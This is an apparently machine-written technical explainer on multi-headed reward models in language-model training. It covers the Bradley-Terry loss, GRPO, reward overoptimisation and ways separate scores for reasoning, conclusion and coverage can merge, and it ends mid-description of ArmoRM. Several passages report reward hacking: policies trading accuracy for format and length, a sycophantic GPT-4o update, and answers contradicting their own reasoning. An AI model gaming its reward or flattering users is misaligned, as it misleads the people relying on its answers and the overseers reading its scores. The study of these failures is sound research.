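# Reward models with separate heads, and whether training keeps their dimensions apart

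## How reward models train language models, and where separate scores can merge

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers use it late in training, once the language model writes fluently, to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The technique spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that score well. Most reward models give each answer one score. A multi-headed reward model gives several, for instance one for the quality of the reasoning, one for the quality of the conclusion and one for coverage, meaning how much of what the question calls for is in the answer.

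Separate scores can show whether an answer lost marks for a bad argument or for leaving half the question unanswered, which a single score cannot. But a language model has one set of weights, and each training step updates them once, so the scores have to be combined before each update.

OpenAI collected separate judgements of answers for InstructGPT, an early and influential model trained with RLHF, but did not train on them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors graded the overall quality of answers from one to seven and also labelled specific problems, such as made-up facts, ignored constraints in the instruction and harmful advice. OpenAI used these labels for evaluation. It trained the reward model on rankings alone, and the model output a single number.

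### From a pair of answers to a score

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

The reward model usually starts life as a language model too. Such a network turns a text into a long vector of numbers, and a last layer turns that vector into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Ouyang and colleagues removed the last layer and trained the remainder to put out a score. The large network that produces the vector is the backbone; the small output layer that replaces the old one is the head. In the default design, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, the head is a linear function of the vector at the answer's last token:

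$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here $h$ is the vector from the backbone, $w$ is a vector of learned weights, one for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. A second head applies its own $w$ and $b$ to the same $h$, which adds a few thousand parameters to a backbone with billions.

The training data are mostly comparisons, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects comparisons to scores. It assigns each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p = e^{r}$ gives

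$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_j-r_i}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the lead $r_i - r_j$, or $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ for short. In words: the chance that people prefer one answer depends only on how far its score lies above the other's. Equal scores mean 50 percent, a lead of one point means 73 percent, a lead of two means 88. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of

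$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the answer that the person chose and $y_r$ the one rejected. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are level, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Ouyang and colleagues got their pairs cheaply by asking for rankings of four to nine answers at a time (nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs). Their labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so a fair amount of what the reward model learned from was disagreement.

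The formula uses only differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary, but their spread reflects how consistently people chose. If labellers nearly always agree about coverage but often split over reasoning, scores from a head fitted to coverage will spread more widely than scores from a head fitted to reasoning. Coverage will then have more influence on an equal-weight sum of the two, even if nobody decided that it should.

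### From a score to an update

Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its answers score higher, usually with a brake. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and the policy's own answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the language model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

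This objective has an exact solution, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Small differences in score turn into large differences in probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, if two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by half a point, the higher-scoring answer ends up about 148 times as likely as the other.

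Nobody can compute that solution over all possible texts, so training approaches it in small steps. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. The advantage is roughly the reward minus what a second large network, the value model, predicted. PPO also clips each step to keep the policy near its previous version.

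Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the value model. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them all and compares each with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four answers that score 3, 3, 1 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The policy then maximises

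$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big)\right].$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in answer $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled the answer, and $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction, clipping removes any gain from moving it further in that step. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04.

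Later users have simplified the formula. For example, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves out the KL term, and the developers of some models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, dropped the division by the standard deviation. In all these versions, $A_i$ is still one number for the whole answer. If an answer argues well but covers little, training raises or lowers the probability of the sentences that make the argument together with the rest of the answer.

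### When the score stops tracking quality

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a research talk, defines it relative to a reference policy and excludes optimising a measure that never had anything to do with quality, since that is a different kind of mistake.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Using human judgement throughout was too expensive, so they replaced it with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling,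 which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

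The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero, the initial policy's level, at twice that distance. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given distance, so its effect resembled early stopping. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course based on the textbook, distinguishes this decline from overfitting, with which it is easily confused. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An overoptimised policy improves on the measure even for new prompts, but the measure no longer reflects what people wanted.

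More recent work relates the peak to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified setting with normally distributed quality, that the achievable gain grows no faster than the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. In the experiments, the best gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity grows slowly, rising by about 40 percent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. They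 selected and reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, so the experiments don't directly show what happens in a training run.

Neither experiment tried separate heads, but if the result holds for them, a head fitted to few comparisons can bear less optimisation than one fitted to many. Because a policy has only one distance from its starting point, reasoning may be well past its peak by the time coverage reaches its own.

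### Four places where dimensions can merge

Suppose a reward model scores each answer on $K$ dimensions. The list of scores is the answer's score profile, and in the common arrangement it passes through the following steps:

$$(r_1,\dots,r_K) \;\longrightarrow\; R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k \;\longrightarrow\; A \;\longrightarrow\; \text{update to the policy}$$

The same chain applies when the scores come from a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. The chain turns a profile of $K$ scores into one update, so the policy's behaviour may reflect only part of the distinction between the dimensions. Collapse is the loss of that distinction, and it can happen at measurement, at aggregation, at normalisation or in behaviour. Small invented examples are enough to show that none of these four kinds of collapse requires another.

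**Measurement.** The heads may all measure the same thing, such as general polish, under different names. If three heads give the same score as each other on every answer, the reward model has only one dimension. Adding the scores loses no information, because a total of 2.4 can only come from three scores of 0.8, and no later step can merge dimensions that were never separate. The policy may still improve in reasoning, conclusion and coverage, if the three happen to go together in its answers.

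**Aggregation.** Even if the heads work perfectly and the weights are equal, different score profiles can have the same total. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) point this out for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. In their mathematical example, one of these is a correct answer in the wrong format and the other is a wrong answer in the right format. The distinction can be lost without normalisation, since best-of-n sampling compares only totals and treats the two as a tie. This doesn't necessarily harm the policy's behaviour, because both profiles score below (1, 1, 1), and a policy that reaches that profile no longer needs to tell them apart.

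Normalisation can merge scores that addition keeps separate. For example, if two pass-or-fail dimensions have weights 1 and 2, each possible total (0, 1, 2 or 3) belongs to exactly one profile. Suppose two answers are sampled per prompt. On one prompt the profiles are (0, 0) and (1, 0), with totals of 0 and 1, and on another they are (0, 0) and (1, 1), with totals of 0 and 3. GRPO subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 on both prompts, so passing one test gets the same advantage as passing both. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found this effect with equally weighted rewards and proposed decoupled normalisation, which rescales each dimension within the group before adding.

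**Behaviour.** Suppose three pass-or-fail dimensions have weights of 1 for reasoning, 2 for conclusion and 4 for coverage, so that every total again identifies its profile. Suppose also that training uses the raw total as the advantage, without normalisation. A policy that moves from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1) raises its total from 1 to 6 but now fails on reasoning. The weights reward this trade even though the total and the advantage are both unambiguous. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the person who set the weights intended it, and often nobody did. Liu and colleagues also report that when one objective is much easier than the others, the policy often concentrates on it regardless of the weights.

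The order of the steps matters when diagnosing a failure, because later steps cannot restore a distinction that an earlier one has removed. Better normalisation, for example, does not help if the heads all track polish. The final behaviour is a poor guide to the cause, since a policy whose coverage improves while its reasoning does not could have gone wrong at any of the four places. Only the intermediate numbers (the correlation between heads, the totals and the advantages) can narrow it down.

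### Mode collapse and ordinary reward hacking

The word "collapse" already has another meaning in this field. In mode collapse, as *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines it, a policy concentrates on a few high-reward answers and suppresses others that are just as valid, so answers to the same prompt become less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this loss of variety in Olmo 3, a family of language models with openly released weights and training data. They drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and estimated how many distinct answers each set contained. The figure fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 after full training, and to 1.3 on grade-school mathematics. Rewards were not always the main cause, because in the models that learned from long worked solutions, imitating those solutions removed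 62 percent of the variety in meaning before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then restored a little of it.

Reinforcement learning can cause mode collapse even when the scores are correct. In the exact solution given earlier, two answers with equal rewards have the same exponential factor, so they keep their relative odds from the reference policy, and a correct but unusual answer remains unusual. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety follows from the objective itself. A score profile does not show this loss because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, the collapsed policy's answers are good on every measured dimension, taken one at a time. A policy can therefore repeat one excellent answer, with full marks for reasoning, conclusion and coverage, without any collapse of dimensions. It is also possible for a policy to give varied answers that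 all neglect reasoning.

In ordinary reward hacking, the score itself is faulty. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxy score was wrong about the answers the policy learned to give, and only the gold model could reveal the error. Dimensions can collapse even when every score is valid, as Yuan and colleagues stress about the failure they observed. They trained a policy on mathematics problems with equal weights for a correct final answer, correct format and acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy score fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A wrong answer in the right format and of the right length earns 2, and the policy had nearly settled at that total. No gold model was needed to notice the failure, because the falling accuracy score was itself a sound measure. Yuan and colleagues still call this "aggregation-induced" reward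 hacking, which is fair if the reward in question is the total.

Real cases can mix the two. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's post-mortem, the developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it overpowered the primary rewards in training. This was ordinary reward hacking, because a click of approval is a faulty measure of a good answer, but the influence of the other rewards was also lost when they were combined with the new one. Offline tests looked good and trial users preferred the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that measured sycophancy separately.

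## Reasoning quality, conclusion quality and coverage as separate scores

A reward model learns whatever distinctions its graders make. If graders lower the mark for reasoning whenever they disagree with the conclusion, a reasoning head trained on those marks will partly measure conclusions, and the two dimensions will have merged before reinforcement learning begins. Good definitions therefore let a grader fill in each score without knowing the other two. The following come close:

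- Reasoning quality is how strongly the stated reasons would support the conclusion if the premises were true. The grader has to know what the conclusion is, but not whether it is right.
- Conclusion quality is whether the answer's final claim is right and settles what the question asked. The grader can cover up the argument and read only the claim.
- Coverage is the share of the points the question calls for that appear in the answer, weighted by importance. The grader works from a list written beforehand and ticks off a point even if the answer handles it badly.

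### Four hard cases

| Answer | Reasoning | Conclusion | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion from a bad argument | Low | High | Depends on the answer |
| Good argument from a false premise | High | Usually low | Depends on the answer |
| Complete survey that decides nothing | Undefined overall | Low | High |
| Short correct answer without the main objection | High, unless the objection defeats the argument | High | Low |

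Two critiques in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) illustrate the first case. Both respond to an argument that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Both correctly conclude that the derivation fails. The first critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a mistake, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The second finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise, since anyone who calls all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. Three raters gave the first critique between 0 and 0.1 for strength and the second the full score of 1.

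False premises are harder to score. "All metals are magnetic, copper is a metal, so copper is magnetic" is a valid argument with a false conclusion, so it earns full marks for reasoning and none for its conclusion. If iron replaces copper, the conclusion becomes true and the answer earns full marks on both, although its main premise is still false. Graders could deduct for the premise under reasoning, but someone who dislikes a conclusion can usually find a premise to dispute, so the two scores would become more correlated. A separate score for false statements works better. Cooper and colleagues have one, called correctness. Under their rubric, a critique can completely refute its target while getting other things wrong, or be entirely correct but irrelevant.

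When a survey reaches no conclusion, the grader can't score how well its reasons support one. The grader can score the survey's smaller inferences instead, or leave the reasoning score blank. A reasoning score of zero would penalize the missing conclusion twice, because the conclusion score already reflects it. Arguing that the evidence leaves the question open does count as reaching a conclusion, and that conclusion may well be right.

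Under the definitions above, the missing objection lowers the short correct answer's coverage score, and it lowers the reasoning score only if the objection would break the inference. The rubric of Cooper and colleagues similarly separates strength (how thoroughly a critique refutes the claims it attacks) from centrality (how much the position would be weakened if those claims were false). Suppose a position rests on two independent grounds, either of which would be enough, and each has a 50 percent chance of being true. The position then has a 75 percent chance of being true. A critique that fully refutes one ground and ignores the other lowers this to 50 percent, a reduction of one third, so it has a strength of 1 and a centrality of about 1/3.

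### Where an answer key exists

Conclusions can be checked against an answer key in arithmetic problems and by running the tests that come with some code. For reasoning, a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, and some collections of school mathematics problems include worked solutions for comparison. In other domains, scoring the reasoning requires judgement. Coverage can be checked against a list of required points, but choosing those points also requires judgement unless the task supplies them, as when a question concerns three given documents.

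Whether a dimension has a ground truth depends on the task. On a question such as whether utilitarianism is correct, reasoning quality, conclusion quality and coverage all lack one. Cooper and colleagues argue that the reasoning on such questions is still easier to rate than the conclusion, because both sides of old philosophical disputes often agree on which arguments matter.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

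Developers often score only the conclusion, because that is what they have answer keys for. This works as a check on reasoning if bad reasoning rarely reaches the right answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in two settings in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's solution with a reference solution, and mismatches between the answer and the working were extremely rare. The second setting was HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs for which people chose the better answer and wrote down why. Here the models acted as judges, critiquing both answers and then naming a winner. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a 7-billion-parameter version of the reward model RM-R1.

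Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of possible answers. A judge that can assess 60 percent of the pairs correctly and guesses on the rest will be right 80 percent of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. A guess at a whole number between 1 and 1,000 is almost never right. Wrong verdicts nearly always came with flawed critiques, so a good critique was strong evidence of a correct verdict, but a correct verdict was much weaker evidence of a good critique.

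A critique counts as "flawed" here if it missed the main points that the human had raised, so a judge with a different but valid objection would also count as flawed. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right label 92 percent of the time when it compared core points with the human critique, and 73 percent of the time when asked directly whether a critique was right, without the human critique. The smaller GPT-5 mini was right 49 percent of the time when asked directly. The sample is tiny, but the gap suggests that reasoning is much harder to score without a reference.

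Another team at Alibaba, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used the same collection to count how many of the human's reasons a judge recovers. GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate points, and the team kept the cases with three to seven of them. Each judge listed five reasons along with its verdict. A further model then matched these one to one with the human's points, so that one vague remark could not earn credit for several. Rationale consistency is the average share recovered,

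$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of human points in case $k$ and $S_k$ is the total credit under the best matching.

The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the right winner about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. In one case, a user asked for advertisements within a limit of 100, and both models preferred the same answer as the human expert. o3's reasons included the actual length of the advertisements and the losing answer's failure to name the product. o3-mini credited the winner for its emoji and for a heading that said it was under 100 characters.

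A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60 percent of the reasons were bad, because two human experts would not list identical reasons, and a judge limited to five reasons cannot recover all seven points in the longest cases. The comparison between models is more reliable, since the scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching ($R^2$ of 0.983). The paper calls the low scores "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to models with hidden goals, but a judge could score this low just by relying on shortcuts.

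When Wang and colleagues trained a judge with GRPO and rewarded only correct verdicts, its reasons got worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on the main set and from 0.24 to 0.17 on a separate set of creative-writing cases. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. A reward that counted the reasons only when the verdict was correct raised rationale consistency to 0.37 on the main set, though only to 0.25 on creative writing. The reward for correct verdicts followed almost the same curve in both runs, so anyone tracking only that number would have missed the difference. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

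Reasoning and conclusion can also diverge within a policy's own answer. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics problems rewritten as four-option questions, with the correct option always A. The reward checked the format and the chosen letter but not the reasoning. They tested the models on 135 problems with the options shuffled. In one response, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that two juice boxes cost 11 and 9 dollars, a difference of 2 dollars. This was option D, but the model put A in the answer tag.

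Mishra and colleagues measured this mismatch in two ways. A simple check compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one. It found the mismatch in 19 percent of that model's test answers, and in none when the training options had also been shuffled. A language model acting as judge found it in 66 percent and 6 percent, respectively. The judge probably overcounts for weak models, since it also reported mismatches in 31 percent of answers from Gemma 3 1B after ordinary shuffled training. Susceptibility varied widely, with the simple check finding mismatches in 29 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2 percent from the 14-billion-parameter version. After 200 further training steps on shuffled options, the rate had returned to zero for Qwen2.5-3B but was still 18 percent for the 1.5B model.

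The experiment is artificial, because nobody would knowingly make A the correct answer to every question. But the conclusion score was right on every training example, and training on it still led some models to give answers that didn't follow from their own reasoning.

### Rewarding the steps

One response is to reward the steps as well as the result. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tried this on the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, using grade-school problems with worked solutions. The step reward was the share of the model's steps whose result matched a calculation in the worked solution, with a penalty for overly long answers. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They also tried three mixtures of the two rewards.

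| Reward | Correct final answers (1,319 problems) | Valid reasoning (45 problems) | Deviation from reference number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.64 |
| 0.1 steps + 0.9 outcome | 49.3% | – | – |
| 0.5 steps + 0.5 outcome | 57.4% | – | – |
| 0.9 steps + 0.1 outcome | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.49 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.49 |

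Rewarding only the steps gave the most correct answers but the fewest valid chains of reasoning. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that it produced more valid steps and stayed closer to the reference length, but their results show the opposite on both counts. Rewarding only the steps produced 10 valid chains out of 45, and rewarding only the outcome produced 18. Each condition was a single training run, so neither this difference nor the ten-point gap in accuracy is reliable.

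If the pattern is real, the step reward may explain it. The reward checked each number separately but did not check whether each step followed from the last, so it is closer to a series of small conclusion scores than to a measure of reasoning. A policy can get much of the reward with a long, contradictory chain that contains the right numbers.

Reference steps are rare outside mathematics. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) scored reasoning without reference steps or an answer key. Its Dimension-level Reward Model combines scores for confidence, relevance and coherence. Confidence is the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its reasoning, plus the total log-probability of its answer. Relevance measures whether the reasoning follows from the question, fits any documents supplied and implies the answer. Coherence is the score from an existing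 reward model with 70 billion parameters. Each score was rescaled within its group of answers, and the three were then added with weights of 0.1 for confidence, 0.2 for relevance and 0.7 for coherence.

To test it, they had a model answer each question several times, picked the reasoning with the highest score and checked the answer that came with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, picking at random gave 67.2 percent correct answers and the weighted mix gave 78.6. Coherence alone also gave 78.6 (the mix was ahead by 0.02 points), while confidence alone did worse than picking at random. For a second model, coherence alone was slightly better than the mix. On this test, most of the improvement came from the coherence score, which one ordinary reward model produces, and the other two dimensions added almost nothing.

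The training results are more favourable to scoring the reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers that were both wrong, so an answer key could not rank them. The model scored 48.4 percent on a mathematics test when the Dimension-level Reward Model ranked the pairs, and 40.0 percent, about the same as before training, when the pairs were chosen at random. The reasoning score therefore carried information that the conclusion score lacked. It is harder to say whether three dimensions are better than one. When neither method used the answer key, training with a different reward model reached 42.6 percent, but that model had 8 billion parameters and the coherence judge had 70 billion, so size could account for the gap.

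### Rating arguments without an answer key

Cooper and colleagues didn't need an answer key because they never asked raters to settle the question. Their dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, each of which defends a position on a topic such as ethics, decision theory, politics or AI safety. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales: centrality, strength, correctness, clarity (whether a careful reader can pin down the meaning), dead weight (the share of the critique that contributes nothing), single issue (whether the critique sticks to one problem) and an overall rating. None of these scales measures coverage. A critique that finds one fatal flaw doesn't need to find a second, although a report on the same position might.

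To compare a judge with a human rater, Cooper and colleagues combine the differences between their ratings. Writing $\Delta$ for the absolute difference on a scale, the loss is

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}.$$

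If the human rates clarity below 0.5, the loss counts only the overall rating and clarity, each with a weight of one half, because a rater who can't tell what a critique means can't judge its strength. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall, where Cooper had given 0 for all three, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. The best model tested, GPT-5, had an average loss of 0.21 over the dataset.

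Centrality and strength enter only as a product because raters often could not tell them apart. Suppose a critique argues that approval voting is bad because it violates a vital criterion. If the violation is real but the criterion is actually trivial, one rater may see a weak attack on a central claim and another a strong attack on a minor one. Both readings are reasonable and give the same low product. The raters kept the two scales because they found them helpful for thinking, but a head trained on either one alone would learn a lot of noise.

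Oesterheld matched Cooper's ratings more closely than GPT-5 did. Oesterheld rated 209 of the critiques that Cooper had rated, with an average loss of 0.14 against Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5. In a separate test on 52 critiques, the raters scored blind and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and three remained. In one case the raters agreed closely on a critique's strength but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true, as separate scores for reasoning and conclusions require.

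Disagreement between raters was harder to remove when a critique relied on intuition. Strength ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.83 for a critique based on whether a person born without legs is really freer than a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Cooper and colleagues accept that people's intuitions and conclusions influence each other, so the reasoning score still partly reflects raters' views of the conclusion. The pool of raters was also small, and Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings.

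*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later post from the same project, describes training a model on only the overall score from these ratings. The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, reads a position and a critique and predicts a digit from 0 to 9 without writing out reasoning. Its rating is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities. The training target was a bell curve around the expert's rating, so that small errors were penalized less than large ones.

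The researchers measured how often the judge put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the human rated far apart. This error was 0.108 before training, against 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 with written reasoning. Training closed about half the gap, and on one split of the data a longer run cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053. The improvement came mostly from scoring bad critiques lower. On one test split, the untrained model gave 0.9 or more to 29 percent of the worst critiques written by language models and to 10 percent of the worst written by people. After training, it gave none of them a score that high. The gains survived when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so they do not depend on particular phrasing, though they could depend on subtler cues that survive rewording.

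The researchers would like to use the judge as a reward model. They expect reward hacking to be a major problem, and it would be harder to trace if each critique had only one score.

### Coverage and what it competes with

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model for coverage (missing information), one for factual errors and one for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. These were three separate networks rather than heads on a shared backbone. The task was to answer ambiguous questions from a set of reference passages. According to their project page, an answer was complete if it covered everything relevant to the question in the passages.

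The relevance model scored each part of a sentence +1 or −1, the factual accuracy model scored each sentence +1 or −1, and the completeness model gave the whole answer a single score. The completeness model was trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss and matched people's judgments on 70.9 percent of pairs. A model trained on overall preferences matched only 57.2 percent of its own comparisons, where chance is 50 percent. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people find it easier to answer a narrow question consistently than one about overall quality.

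They then varied the weight on relevance and left the other two alone:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

The first two scores are the share of text segments without a predicted error. The zero point of the completeness score is arbitrary. Halving one weight made the answers almost 50% longer, more complete and more accurate, but less relevant. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance model penalised background material from the passages, and that the policy made more factual errors without this material.

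Removing a reward model had larger effects. Without the relevance model, average length rose from 102 to 179 and completeness from 0.27 to 0.74, because the policy had started copying long stretches of the passages. A grader following the definition of coverage, which credits every point that appears, would have to give those answers high marks. Coverage can be scored separately, but rewarding it alone is risky because adding text seldom lowers the score. Without the factual model, the policy gave short, direct answers but made more things up. Without the completeness model, answers stayed concise and accurate but left out relevant information.

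Most of these figures come from the same reward models used to train the policy, so they are weak evidence of how readers would judge the answers. For the middle setting, Wu and colleagues also asked people to compare the answers with those of a policy trained on overall preferences. These readers found the answers more complete in 19.5 percent of cases, less complete in 9.5 percent and equally complete in the rest. For the other two settings, Wu and colleagues inspected 30 examples themselves, and 24 showed the expected trade-off between relevance and completeness.

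## Ways to build a reward model with several heads

Wu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their three scores. Most later designs put the heads on one shared backbone, so the large network runs only once per answer. These designs differ in which labels they use to train the heads, whether that training also changes the backbone, and how they combine the scores into one number.

### Linear heads and a gate

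Developers often turn ratings into comparisons before training a reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, pointed out that this wastes information, because a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their reward model, ArmoRM, learns from the ratings directly. It has 19 linear heads, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, fitted to eight datasets by least squares:

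$$\min_{W}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W^{\top}h(x,y)-s\big\|^2.$$

Here $s$ is the list of ratings, $h$ is the backbone's vector and $W$ holds one column of weights for each head. Wang and colleagues took the backbone from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and froze it. This splits the problem into separate regressions, which an ordinary processor can solve. Training one head doesn't affect the others, but it can't improve the backbone either. If training on overall preferences made good reasoning and good style look alike in $h$, a linear head can't separate them.

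A second small network, the gate, sets the weights. It reads only the backbone's vector for the prompt, $h(x)$, and puts out 19 weights $\alpha_k(x)$ that are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k \alpha_k(x)\,\big(r_k-\lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\big).$$

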